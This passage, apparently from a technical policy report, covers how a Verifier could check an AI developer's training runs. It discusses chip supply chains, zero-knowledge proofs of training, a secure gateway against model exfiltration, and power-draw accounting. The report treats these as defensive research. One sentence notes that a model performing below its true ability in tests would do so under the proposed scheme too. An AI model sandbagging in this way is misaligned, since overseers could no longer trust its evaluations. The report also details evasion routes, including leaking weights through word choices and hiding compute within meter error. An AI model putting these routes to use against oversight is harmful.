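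Tamper-evident enclosures would make physical attacks riskier for the Prover. Both sides would seal the servers, cameras would watch them, and inspectors would open a random sample. But large clusters break down often. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. Not every interruption requires opening a server, but each one that does would break a seal and require someone the Verifier trusts to be present.

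Some recent designs avoid relying on the chip's own attestation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system for existing AI hardware that depends on guards and inspectors to make sure the monitoring equipment is wired correctly. Signing keys and tamper-evident seals are never its only defence, and the two sides never have to trust the same chip.

### Who made the chip?

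Even if nobody has opened a chip, trusting it requires trusting its maker. The Verifier and the Prover have different reasons to distrust a supplier, and changing suppliers mostly shifts the distrust from one party to the other.

| Chips in the cluster come from | What the Verifier fears | What the Prover fears |
|---|---|---|
| The Verifier's country | The Prover has extracted the keys | A back door for spying or sabotage |
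| The Prover's country | The maker kept copies of the keys, or built chips that misreport their software | Little from the maker itself |
| A third country | The Prover has extracted the keys or won over the maker | The Verifier has won over the maker |

Domestic chips protect even the Prover less than they appear to. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* warns that spies can also recruit people in a domestic factory. Another notes that chipmakers license parts of their designs from other companies and often know little about how secure those parts are. A chip made entirely at home may therefore contain parts designed abroad.

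Publishing the design of the root of trust would let both sides examine it. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a dedicated security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly developed Caliptra, an open-source block for building into larger data-centre chips. Baker and colleagues caution that with any open design, the Verifier has to confirm that the root of trust really controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. Even a flawless root of trust does not help if the processor next to it can start software that the root of trust never measures.

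The parties would still have to take apart and scan a sample of chips, as with snapshot firmware, to check that the factory built what the design specifies. Scanning can also help with a weakness in attestation. Firmware measures itself, so malicious firmware could report the hash of a legitimate version. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the part of the chip's memory that stores the first start-up program. For later programs, the two sides could create the reference hashes together by simulating an approved start-up, so neither would have to get them from the chipmaker.

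Scanning destroys the chips, so a large sample is expensive. If the maker has altered 1 per cent of them, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip requires scanning about 300, worth about 9 million dollars. If the maker has altered 0.1 per cent, the same chance requires scanning almost 3,000, worth about 90 million dollars.

Checking a sample of chips protects the Verifier better than the Prover. A Prover that wants to hide a large run needs thousands of chips that misreport their software, so a modest sample will probably include one. A foreign saboteur may need only one chip that fails at the right moment, because the chips in a large run wait for one another. The Prover can reduce the risk of spying by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks, but a back door might still respond to a date or to something in the data.

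Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an essay on making enclave hardware verifiable, starts with the question of whether an inspection can tell if the keys embedded in a chip are trustworthy. If the factory wrote the key into the chip, no scan can show whether anyone kept a copy, because the chip looks the same either way. Alternatively, the chip could generate its own key after delivery, with both sides present to register the public half. The scan would then have to establish that the circuit draws a truly random number rather than following a sequence the maker can predict.

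*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of malicious circuits mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture, before the buyer has anything to inspect. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) assessed countermeasures from design through manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues take several threats from this work that call for different checks. A licensed part of the design may be malicious from the start, in which case the chip will still match its blueprint. A factory may change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing the visible layout. Someone may replace a piece of silicon when the parts are assembled into a package. A software update cannot repair any of these once the chip is in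 use.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several techniques and applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips. Neutral bodies would do the verification, and chipmakers would share data in ways that protect their secrets. This would give each side more reason to believe the other's attestations. But chipmakers would then face the same conflict between proof and secrecy, because they guard their designs as closely as AI developers guard their weights. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm chipmakers less than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken many leading chip designs.

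### What the certificate gives away

The hashes in a certificate hide the weights, code and data, as long as the Prover adds a random number to anything a rival could guess, such as a public dataset, before hashing it. Anyone who sees the certificate can read the other entries. The number of chips and the hours they ran show roughly how much computation went into the model, and the dates show when the Prover trained it. Links between certificates show which of the Prover's models were built from which, so a rival could see how many versions share the same base and how quickly the Prover improves them.

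Attestation reports add a risk for the Prover because they identify the firmware version on each chip. A hostile Verifier could look up known flaws in those versions and learn where the cluster is vulnerable.

An enclave could keep most of this private by doing the checks itself. It could follow the links, add up the computation, compare the firmware with an approved list, and sign only a statement that the model stayed within the limit. But then the Verifier could no longer compare the chip-hours with power readings or inspection records, and would depend even more on the enclave.

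## Can zero-knowledge proofs replace trust in the hardware?

A signed certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover would instead prove mathematically that a computation is correct. The weights, data and code could stay on the Prover's machines, and the Verifier could check the proof on a laptop with software it wrote itself.

A zero-knowledge proof system has these properties:

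- Completeness: if the claim is true and the Prover follows the procedure, the Verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the Verifier rejects it except with negligible probability, whatever the Prover tries.
- Zero knowledge: the Verifier learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the secrets behind it.

For large computations, the proof should also be succinct, meaning it is short and takes far less work to check than the computation took to run.

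### Proving a product of two secret matrices

Most of the work in training a language model is matrix multiplication, so a proof of training consists largely of proofs that one matrix is the product of two others. Suppose the Prover publishes C and wants to show that it equals AB without revealing A or B:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

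The Prover first commits to every number in A and B. It uses a kind of commitment that anyone can combine: from the commitments to x and y, the Verifier can compute the commitment to x + 2y without learning either number. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The Verifier picks two random numbers, here 2 and 3. Adding twice the second row of A to the first gives (7, 10). Adding three times the second column of B to the first gives (23, 31). Doing both to C gives 471. If C is correct, the mixed row times the mixed column must also give 471, and it does: 7 × 23 + 10 × 31 = 471. The Verifier can calculate the 471 but has only commitments to the mixed row and column.
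2. The Prover picks a random row (3, 5) and a random column (4, 2) as masks and commits to them. It also commits to their product, 22, and to the sum of the cross products, (3, 5) times (23, 31) plus (7, 10) times (4, 2), which is 272.
3. The Verifier sends another random number, here 6.
4. The Prover multiplies the mixed row and column by 6, adds the masks, and reveals the results: (45, 65) and (142, 188). The Verifier uses the commitments to confirm that the Prover formed them correctly.
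5. The Verifier multiplies the revealed row by the revealed column and gets 18,610. It then combines the commitments to confirm that 22 + 6 × 272 + 36 × 471 is also 18,610.

The last step works because of a rule from school algebra. With a and b for the mixed row and column, s and t for the masks, and e for the random number,

$$(s+ea)(t+eb)=st+e(sb+at)+e^2ab$$

If the Prover had claimed a false product, the two sides would agree for at most two values of e, and the Prover had to commit to 22 and 272 before it knew e. Real systems draw e from so many possible values that a cheating Prover has almost no chance of guessing it. They also calculate modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A masked number is then equally likely to take any value, whatever the secret is, so the Verifier learns nothing about the secret from it.

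### Why training is harder to prove

For each matrix multiplication that produces a prediction, the backward pass needs two more to calculate the gradient. The optimiser then takes square roots and divides. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a proof of a whole run has to link millions of steps.

Rounding is a further obstacle. Proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions never matters, but GPUs round as they go, so the order can change the result. Mixing the rows of a rounded product usually gives a slightly different result from multiplying the mixed rows, so the mixing test in step 1 would reject honest work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give this as the reason Freivalds' algorithm, a standard shortcut of this kind, does not work on GPU arithmetic.

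Most systems avoid the problem by converting every number to fixed point, so that at a scale of 10,000, 0.1234 becomes 1,234. For functions that are hard to express with additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, they look up values in a public table. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. The difference matters little for a single answer from a finished model, but in training it grows from step to step. The calculation in the proof would end with different weights from the real ones unless the Prover also trained in fixed point.

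Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would take roughly 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, proving one day of training would occupy the same cluster for almost 1,400 years. They also expected that the Prover would be unable to keep its model architecture secret.

### From a thousand weights to billions

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that sorts items into two classes. The model had about 1,000 weights and was trained on 262,144 items. The Prover needed close to an hour for a phase that depended on the data and up to ten minutes for the rest, and the proof was 350 megabytes. Srivastava and colleagues quote only 72 seconds for one training pass, probably because that figure leaves out part of the work.

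*zkDL* (2023) proved each training step of an eight-layer neural network with ten million weights in less than a second, using batches of 64 examples. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented a system called Kaizen, which took 15 minutes per step to prove the training of a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with ten million weights. Srivastava and colleagues describe this version as simplified. Kaizen merges the proof of each step with the proof of all earlier steps, so the result stays at 1.63 megabytes and the Verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds, however long the run. The Prover's work still grows with every step, and at that rate three million steps would take about 86 years.

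*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) covers language models, but only fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens, and a final proof of four to six megabytes. These figures are self-reported, and a Verifier would want someone else to reproduce them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a similar system, VeriLoRA, which proved one LoRA step for a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. Because most of the weights stay frozen, neither system shows what it would take to prove the training of such a model from scratch.

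### Proving the result instead of the training

A Prover can follow the training procedure perfectly and still bias the model through its choice of random seed, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. Their method therefore proves that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, regardless of how the Prover found it. The method requires a convex problem, in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best overall, so it doesn't apply to training neural networks.

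In October, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, applied the same general idea to language models:

1. The Verifier chooses a measure, such as the average prediction error, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The Prover commits to the finished weights.
3. The Verifier chooses test texts and sends them to the Prover.
4. The Prover runs the committed model on the texts and proves what score it got.

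The name stands for "proof of training", but the proof certifies only the outcome. It includes no gradients, optimiser or training data. A model that was stolen, trained on forbidden data, or trained with ten times the permitted computation would get the same certificate if it scored the same. The system can therefore help establish whether the finished model has the required properties (subgoal 1.B), but not that the Prover did the declared training (1.A).

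The proof is fast because it covers a single evaluation. Liang and colleagues estimate that it takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using a single A100 GPU and 512 tokens of text. They added up measurements of individual operations on synthetic data to get these times. Committing to the weights takes about two minutes per billion weights and is done only once, so a model with two trillion weights would need about three days on one GPU.

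Rival states would find some of the scheme's conditions hard to accept. The model's architecture is public, and the Prover sees the test texts, although too late to change the committed model. The proof covers a fixed-point copy of the weights, so the two sides would have to establish that the copy behaves like the model in use. If a model performs below its true ability in tests, it would do so under this scheme as well.

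| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | Up to 10 minutes, plus about an hour beforehand | 350 MB |
| *zkDL* | Training steps | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | Under a second per step | – |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | All training steps so far | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB |
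| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | Language model, additional weights only | 17–31 seconds per step | 4–6 MB |
| Liang and colleagues (zkLLMPoT) | A test score | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds per test | 18–21 MB |

### Proving random samples of a real run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not try to prove every calculation. Their design records the run as it happens and proves only a random sample of the record:

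1. Before training, the Prover writes a private specification of one complete training step. It lists every operation, the number format, the order of additions and the rule for choosing each batch. The Prover publishes one hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The Verifier commits to a secret random seed.
2. The Verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The Prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. This "genesis proof" ties the specification to a program that really runs.
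3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The Prover publishes the roots in a chain in which each link depends on the one before.
4. When training ends, the Verifier signs the last link, which fixes the record. Only then does it reveal its seed, which determines the steps, layers and table entries to check.
5. For each selected step, the Prover reloads the weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs and feeds the results into a checking program. The program confirms that they match the published roots and recalculates the selected entries.

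The published hash has the form

$$h=H\big(H(\text{specification})\,\Vert\,R(\text{data})\,\Vert\,R(W_0)\big)$$

where H is a hash function, R is a Merkle root and $W_0$ is the set of starting weights. The Verifier's commitment to its seed prevents it from choosing a different sample after seeing the record.

The checking program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program on secret inputs and proves that it ran correctly. Both sides can read the checking program, but the specification is a secret input. The architecture that Baker and colleagues expected the Prover to reveal can therefore stay private. The proofs combine into a file of about 200 kilobytes.

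The design also handles rounding. The proof represents a floating-point number's sign, exponent and significant digits as whole numbers, and uses equations, called constraints, to express the rules for multiplying, adding and rounding. It therefore checks the result the GPU actually produced. This requires the GPUs to be fully deterministic, which slows training somewhat.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication followed by one addition takes about 90 constraints, and that a GPU can prove a million constraints a second. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, multiplies a table of 2,048 × 16,384 numbers by one of 16,384 × 16,384 several times in each layer. Proving one of these products in full would take 1,024 GPUs more than 13 hours. Proving 4,605 random entries of the result would take the same GPUs about seven seconds.

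The Prover must be able to reproduce any step that the Verifier might choose. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 810 gigabytes. Saving them at each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, but saving them at every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The Prover could recreate older steps from checkpoints, or the Verifier could check the run in shorter stretches, with a new seed for each, before the Prover deletes anything.

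### What a small deviation could hide

The number 4,605 comes from the sampling formula. If 1 per cent of the entries in a table are false, the probability of missing all of them is

$$0.99^{4605}\approx10^{-20}$$

The probability rises quickly for smaller deviations:

| Share of false entries | Chance that 4,605 checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |
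| 0.01 per cent | 63 per cent |
| One in a million | 99.5 per cent |

A table of 16,384 × 16,384 weights has 268 million entries, so a Prover could falsify the updates to almost 27,000 of them and still escape detection 63 per cent of the time, even if the Verifier examined that table. The changed weights would then become the legitimate starting point for the next step. Changing that many weights might be enough for the kind of backdoor that Choi and colleagues worried about. Detecting a deviation this small with the same certainty as one of 0.1 per cent takes 46,052 checks and about ten times as much proving. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the smallest deviation that would benefit a cheat as an open problem.

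To catch cheating, the Verifier also has to pick a false step to examine. In one example from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it examines 1,000 steps, and 1 per cent of all steps are false. The chance of missing every false step is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4×10⁻⁵, far larger than 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.1 per cent of the steps are false, the Verifier misses them all 37 per cent of the time, even though they would cover 12 billion tokens of the illustrative run. If only one step is false, the chance of finding it is one in 3,000. The researchers acknowledge that their method detects large-scale cheating and does not guarantee that every step was correct.

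Faulty chips are a further complication because they could make an honest Prover fail a check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of ten million GPU-hours suffers 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which the hardware changes a number without reporting it. Nobody can tell a single such error from deliberate tampering, so a dishonest Prover could blame its tampering on the hardware.

### Enforcing a limit on computation

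The same proofs can enforce a cap while training is still under way. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but relies on developers to report their own totals. Under the proposed scheme, the Prover publishes a maximum before training, and every step proof includes a running total:

$$F(t)=F(t-1)+f(t),\qquad F(t)\le F_{\max}$$

Here f(t) is the number of operations that the private specification implies for step t. If each step takes 2×10¹⁷ operations and the maximum is 6×10²³, the Prover can't produce a valid proof for any step after the three-millionth. The Verifier sees the total but not the specification.

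The counter includes only declared operations, so a cheat would try to do more work than it declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a check for each way of doing this:

- A larger model: wider weight tables would not fit the Merkle tree of starting weights. Extra layers would produce gradients that do not follow from the declared ones.
- More data: suppose the Prover trains on α times as much data as it committed to. Q random checks of the input then detect this with probability $1-\alpha^{-Q}$. For twice the data, seven checks give a 99 per cent chance of detection. For 10 per cent more it takes 49 checks, and for 1 per cent more it takes 463.
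- More steps: a network tap would count more rounds of communication between servers than the Prover declared.

These checks would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 for a run with a budget of $100 million. The Prover could make other commitments in the same way, for example that it used no reinforcement learning or that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the data. Claims about data are harder to enforce, because a proof that the classifier found nothing is weak evidence if the Prover has disguised the text.

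### Measurements, estimates and open problems

Most of the cost figures are projections:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.6–8.2 per cent slower training with deterministic arithmetic | Measured on eight GPUs with a model of seven billion weights |
| 0.5–1.5 per cent for computing the Merkle roots | Estimate for an optimised routine; a less optimised one added 1.6–3.3 per cent |
| 2–10 per cent in total for Llama 3.1 405B | Sum of the two rows above |
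| 90 constraints per multiplication and addition | Estimate, with a plausible range of 50 to 150 |
| One million constraints per second per GPU | Assumption that may be optimistic |
| $326,000 for proofs during a $100 million run | Calculated from the previous two rows |
| 36 months to a deployable proof of concept | Estimate that depends on progress on several open problems |

With the less optimised hashing routine, the total would be about 3 to 12 per cent. The proving estimates also assume that a step covers 2,048 tokens. A batch of four million tokens contains about 2,000 pieces of that size, so the Verifier would have to sample among those as well.

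Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude below the estimate of Baker and colleagues, but their figure is for recording a run and proving a few samples, while the earlier estimate is for proving the whole run. Under the new design, proving one complete step would cost an estimated $14,000, and even that proof checks only a sample of the entries. Proving 1,000 complete steps would cost $14 million, and proving all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The $326,000 package includes only ten complete steps, along with many cheaper checks of single operations and layers.

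The biggest technical risk is backpropagation, the method that calculates the gradient. In their outlook, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with a million or more weights. This conflicts with Kaizen and zkDL, which both report proofs of training with ten million weights. In the detailed list of problems, the team makes the narrower claim that nobody has done it for a complete language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. That claim is consistent with the earlier work, because the earlier systems used exact whole-number arithmetic, and those for language models trained only additional weights. The team wants a proof for a language model with at least a million weights in which the gradient exactly matches the GPU's. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

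Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 12 other open problems. Each type of GPU adds in its own order and rounds in its own way, so each currently needs its own hand-built constraints. If the Prover uses domestically made chips, the Verifier would have to learn how they round from the manufacturer or by testing them. Training entirely in whole numbers would remove the rounding problem and make the mixing shortcut usable again, but the researchers know of no frontier model trained that way. Somebody also has to build a tool that turns ordinary training code into the private specification. Errors in the tool would damage completeness but not soundness, since they could make an honest Prover's proofs fail but would not help a dishonest one pass. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

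### What the Verifier still learns

The proofs hide the weights, the data and the intermediate values. In Liang and colleagues' system, the commitments to the weights would hide them even from a rival with unlimited computing power, so a government that stored the commitments could not use better computers to recover the weights later.

The records around the proofs reveal more. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an outsider could work out only the number of layers, from the length of the chain, and the model's approximate size, for instance from the storage it needs. However, their security analysis treats the number of training steps, the training schedule and other hyperparameters as public too. A published computation limit shows how large a run the Prover is planning. If the Prover publishes each link as it trains, a rival can also time the steps and notice when the run stops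 or speeds up. Companies may already have to disclose some of this to their own regulators, but a government might be less willing to tell a rival about a military model.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof, like a flawless training log, shows that a calculation is correct, but not that it was the only calculation performed. The Prover could have carried out a forbidden run on other chips at the same time, or could copy the finished weights and continue training them in secret. A better proof system would not help, because the statement the Prover proved is true in both cases.

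A proof also doesn't show where the calculation took place. The Prover could do the declared training on a hidden cluster and use the declared cluster for something else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that if all the commitments come from the Prover, it could fabricate a consistent record of computations that the cluster never performed. They therefore use network taps to record traffic independently of the Prover, and require the proofs to match that traffic.

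Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the chips that do the arithmetic, but the Verifier would still have to trust the device that ties the arithmetic to a particular cluster. In the version of this device that would be quicker to deploy, network cards sign their own records, so the Verifier would again depend on keys inside hardware in the Prover's building. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider separate taps owned by the Verifier necessary against well-resourced adversaries. Neither version can capture traffic between GPUs inside a single server.

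## How can a verifier know that the cluster did nothing else?

A flawless log or proof of one training run does not rule out a second, secret one. The Prover could leave a few thousand chips out of the record, switch between declared and secret work every few minutes, or run both at once, since a declared job rarely uses a chip's full capacity. The Verifier therefore needs evidence about the whole cluster, preferably from equipment outside the Prover's chips. This equipment can monitor the cables and power supply of a known data centre, but it cannot detect data centres that the Prover has hidden.

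### Fingerprinting everything that leaves

Cankaya and colleagues concentrate on the results of a secret run rather than on the run itself. A secretly trained model is of limited use while it is stuck inside a monitored building, so they designed a Secure Gateway Device to stop it from leaving over the cables. Every link between the chips and the outside world has to pass through the gateway. Outgoing data goes through these stages:

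1. The two sides prepare random numbers in advance. Each side's generator first commits to a number and then reveals it, and the gateway combines the two. If the Prover's number is 0110 and the Verifier's is 1010, writing 0 where the digits agree and 1 where they differ gives 1100. As long as one side chose at random, the other can't steer the result.
2. A component called the active warden rewrites the header of each data packet. Headers contain fields that the sender can choose freely, and a choice can carry a message. The warden fills these fields with the shared random numbers, sets padding to zero, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program.
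3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message either.
4. A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the contents of one or more packets and sends only the hash to the Verifier, over a separate optical fibre. The Prover stores the contents.
5. A device under the Prover's control re-times the hashes on their way out, in case the Verifier's processor tries to leak information through their timing.
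6. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes. The Prover must produce the matching contents and show, in a replay facility, that the declared work generates them.

The header fields matter because the choice of port number alone can carry about 15 bits per connection. Fixed values would close this channel, but attackers could predict them and hijack connections, so the warden uses random ones.

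Neither side has to trust the other's processors, whoever made them, because passive splitters give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. These splitters divide a beam of light in two without any electronics. The Prover can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else reaches the Verifier, and the Verifier can confirm that the re-timing device passed the hashes on unchanged.

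### What the gateway costs, and what could still get out

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that serves customers. If each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token is sent in its own 200-byte packet, the cluster sends out 40 gigabytes a second. The Prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing every packet separately would leave the Verifier with 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Using one hash for every 150 packets would reduce this to 1.3 petabytes.

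These are upper limits, because real systems package data more efficiently. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, with the parts adding comparatively little. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades, but the gateway was still a design in June 2026. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre often carries 100 gigabits a second.

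Some information could still leave the cluster unnoticed. When a language model answers a question, small rounding differences can change which word it picks, so a checker that tolerates such differences lets the Prover hide data in the choice of words. The team estimates that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could then send out 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would close most of this channel. A similar problem could arise when a declared model leaves a training cluster, because a checker that tolerates rounding differences in the weights would let the Prover hide data in their last digits.

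Faked hardware failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too little for a model but enough for a short message. A secret run whose useful result is a single answer could therefore succeed even if its model never left the building. The gateway also does not limit hidden data entering the cluster, so the Prover could disguise the code and data for a secret run as customers' questions. If the Prover later left the agreement and removed the equipment, it would still have the model.

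All of this assumes that the gateway is the only way out. The whole data centre would need the kind of physical security proposed for a trusted cluster, as well as protection against signals sent over the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others.

The hashes could reveal short texts. If each one covered a single token, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary beforehand and look up each match. The team calculates that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could identify meaningful sequences of just under seven tokens within a month. It recommends sending at least ten tokens together or hashing about 100 packets at a time. Longer texts would be safe, but the number and timing of the hashes would still reveal how much traffic the cluster handles, when its customers are most active and when it stops for repairs. The Prover could hide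 these patterns with dummy traffic, but this would add to the data that must be stored and checked.

### Taps between the chips

Network taps inside the cluster could provide evidence of a secret run. A secret run spread over many servers would have to send its gradients or weights over the same cables as the declared work, so a large enough random sample of the traffic would probably contain some of them. The Verifier would still need a way to recognise them.

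Baker and colleagues outline how such a check might work. Tamper-evident taps record random samples of the data going into and out of the servers, including kernels, which are the small programs that tell a GPU what to calculate. Chips that both sides have secured then rerun some of these kernels to confirm that they do what the Prover says. The last step, which nobody has solved, is to compare the kernels and data with the declared code to establish that the cluster ran that code and nothing else.

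The taps could also test how much memory is free. They would upload enough random data to fill most of the cluster's memory, then request it back. If the cluster returned all of it, that memory could not also have been holding a large secret model at that moment. The Prover might have moved the model to a storage drive first, so the inspectors would have to account for those drives too.

The volume of data is a problem. If each of the 1,536 servers in a 12,288-chip cluster sends 100 gigabytes a second, 154 terabytes pass through the taps every second. Keeping one packet in a million would still produce 13 terabytes a day. Traffic between individual chips or between a chip and its memory is about ten times faster, and the connections are often proprietary or sealed into the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues therefore expect taps between servers to be easier to build, but these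 would miss any job that runs entirely within one server, so a Prover could train many small models this way and send little or nothing through the taps.

Secure enclaves make this harder because they encrypt the traffic that the taps are supposed to record. The Prover could give the keys only to checking equipment that it supervises, or switch the enclaves off during normal operation. Cankaya and colleagues present taps inside the cluster as an additional defence alongside the gateway, and say they will describe them in later work.

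Internal taps expose far more than a gateway does. The samples contain parts of the weights, gradients and training data, so they would have to stay encrypted in the Prover's custody until a trusted cluster examined them. Even the timing and size of the transfers could reveal to a rival how long each training step takes and how the Prover divides its model among the chips.

### Subtracting the declared work from the total

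Another approach, called compute accounting, is to work out how much computing the cluster did and subtract what the Prover declared. Baker and colleagues propose measuring power draw and other physical signals, then looking for signs of undeclared work, such as declared jobs that took longer than they should, chips that used more power than those jobs required, or detailed patterns in the measurements that don't fit the declared jobs.

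Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and the Verifier can determine their use only to within 5 per cent of total capacity. The Prover could then hide the work of about 5,000 chips. That would be enough for Shavit's example of a forbidden run, which needed about 4,030 chips for a year. To rule out such a run, the Verifier would have to reduce the error to about 4 per cent, or to about 0.4 per cent if the cluster had a million chips.

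The accounts also depend on how much computing the declared work needs. Suppose a declared run reached 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, while a well-tuned version would have reached 50. The run could have finished in four-fifths of the time, leaving a fifth of the cluster's time unexplained. The Prover may have used that time for secret work, or it may have written slow code. Baker and colleagues say that predicting the best achievable speed for a given job and cluster still needs research.

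A Prover can exploit this uncertainty by overstating its declared work. It might pad a program with calculations that serve no purpose, or count the same work more than once. Re-execution would confirm that the program gives the declared results, but not that the cluster performed all the declared calculations. The Verifier could look for near-identical jobs and require the Prover to reproduce intermediate results as well as final ones. Baker and colleagues consider useless calculations the hardest of these problems, because a person or program must read the code and judge what is unnecessary. A ban on duplication would be impractical because honest developers repeat work after crashes and run similar experiments many times.

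A rival could learn from the accounts how busy the cluster is and how efficiently the Prover uses its chips. A trusted cluster could do the subtraction and report only whether the gap was acceptable, but a Verifier who owned the power meters would still see the readings.

### How much work could a power meter miss?

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examined how closely power measurements can limit secret work on a single chip. The energy that the chip uses over a given period is

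$$E=r_dC_d+r_sC_s+E_0$$

Here $C_d$ and $C_s$ are the numbers of declared and secret operations, $r_d$ and $r_s$ are the energy used per operation, and $E_0$ is the energy used for everything else, such as leakage and idling. The Verifier measures the total energy $E$ and is assumed to have confirmed $C_d$. It doesn't know the other quantities, and the energy per operation varies widely. On NVIDIA A100 chips, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take less energy to multiply than others.

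The Verifier has to accept any reading that an honest run could have produced. If the declared work used little energy, the Prover could have spent the difference on secret work. That work also has to fit into the time left over. Let $h$ be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. Measured against the same capacity, the secret work cannot exceed

$$\beta(h)=\min\left[h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}{r_s}+b,\;(1-h)\gamma\right]$$

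Here $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest energy per operation for declared work, $b$ allows for the uncertainty in $E_0$, and $\gamma$ is the speed of the secret work's number format relative to the declared one. With declared work in 16 bits and secret work in 8 bits, $r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}$ is 1.09 picojoules, $r_s$ is 0.51 picojoules, $b$ is about 0.26 and $\gamma$ is 2. At $h=0.42$, the energy limit is 0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. In the worst case, the verifier cannot use the meter to rule out secret work equal to 116 per cent of what the chip could do in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period.

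That figure assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible. But in an actual test, the A100 study hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity while keeping total energy the same as in an honest run.

The limit falls as the Verifier gains information or makes further assumptions. Each row in the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| Added condition | Most secret work the meter cannot exclude |
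|---|---|
| The Verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work | 116 per cent |
| The Verifier has rerun the declared work at a known clock speed and memory use, and measured its energy | 34 per cent |
| Secret operations cost at least as much as those in a tested piece of a language model | 7.1 per cent |
| The chip was not in its coldest idle state | 5.9 per cent |

A Verifier who knew that the secret work used 16-bit numbers, as training probably would, could lower the first figure to 66 per cent and the second to 23 per cent. A serious obstacle is that no method for independently confirming the clock speed was ready for use. Without that confirmation, the limit stays close to 100 per cent even if the Verifier reruns the declared work.

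Even if every condition were met, this analysis therefore could not quite justify an error as low as 5 per cent. The measurements also come from the chips' own sensors rather than an outside meter. The analysis gives no limit for a whole data centre, where the Prover could divide the work among many chips as it liked.

### Recognising training from its power signal

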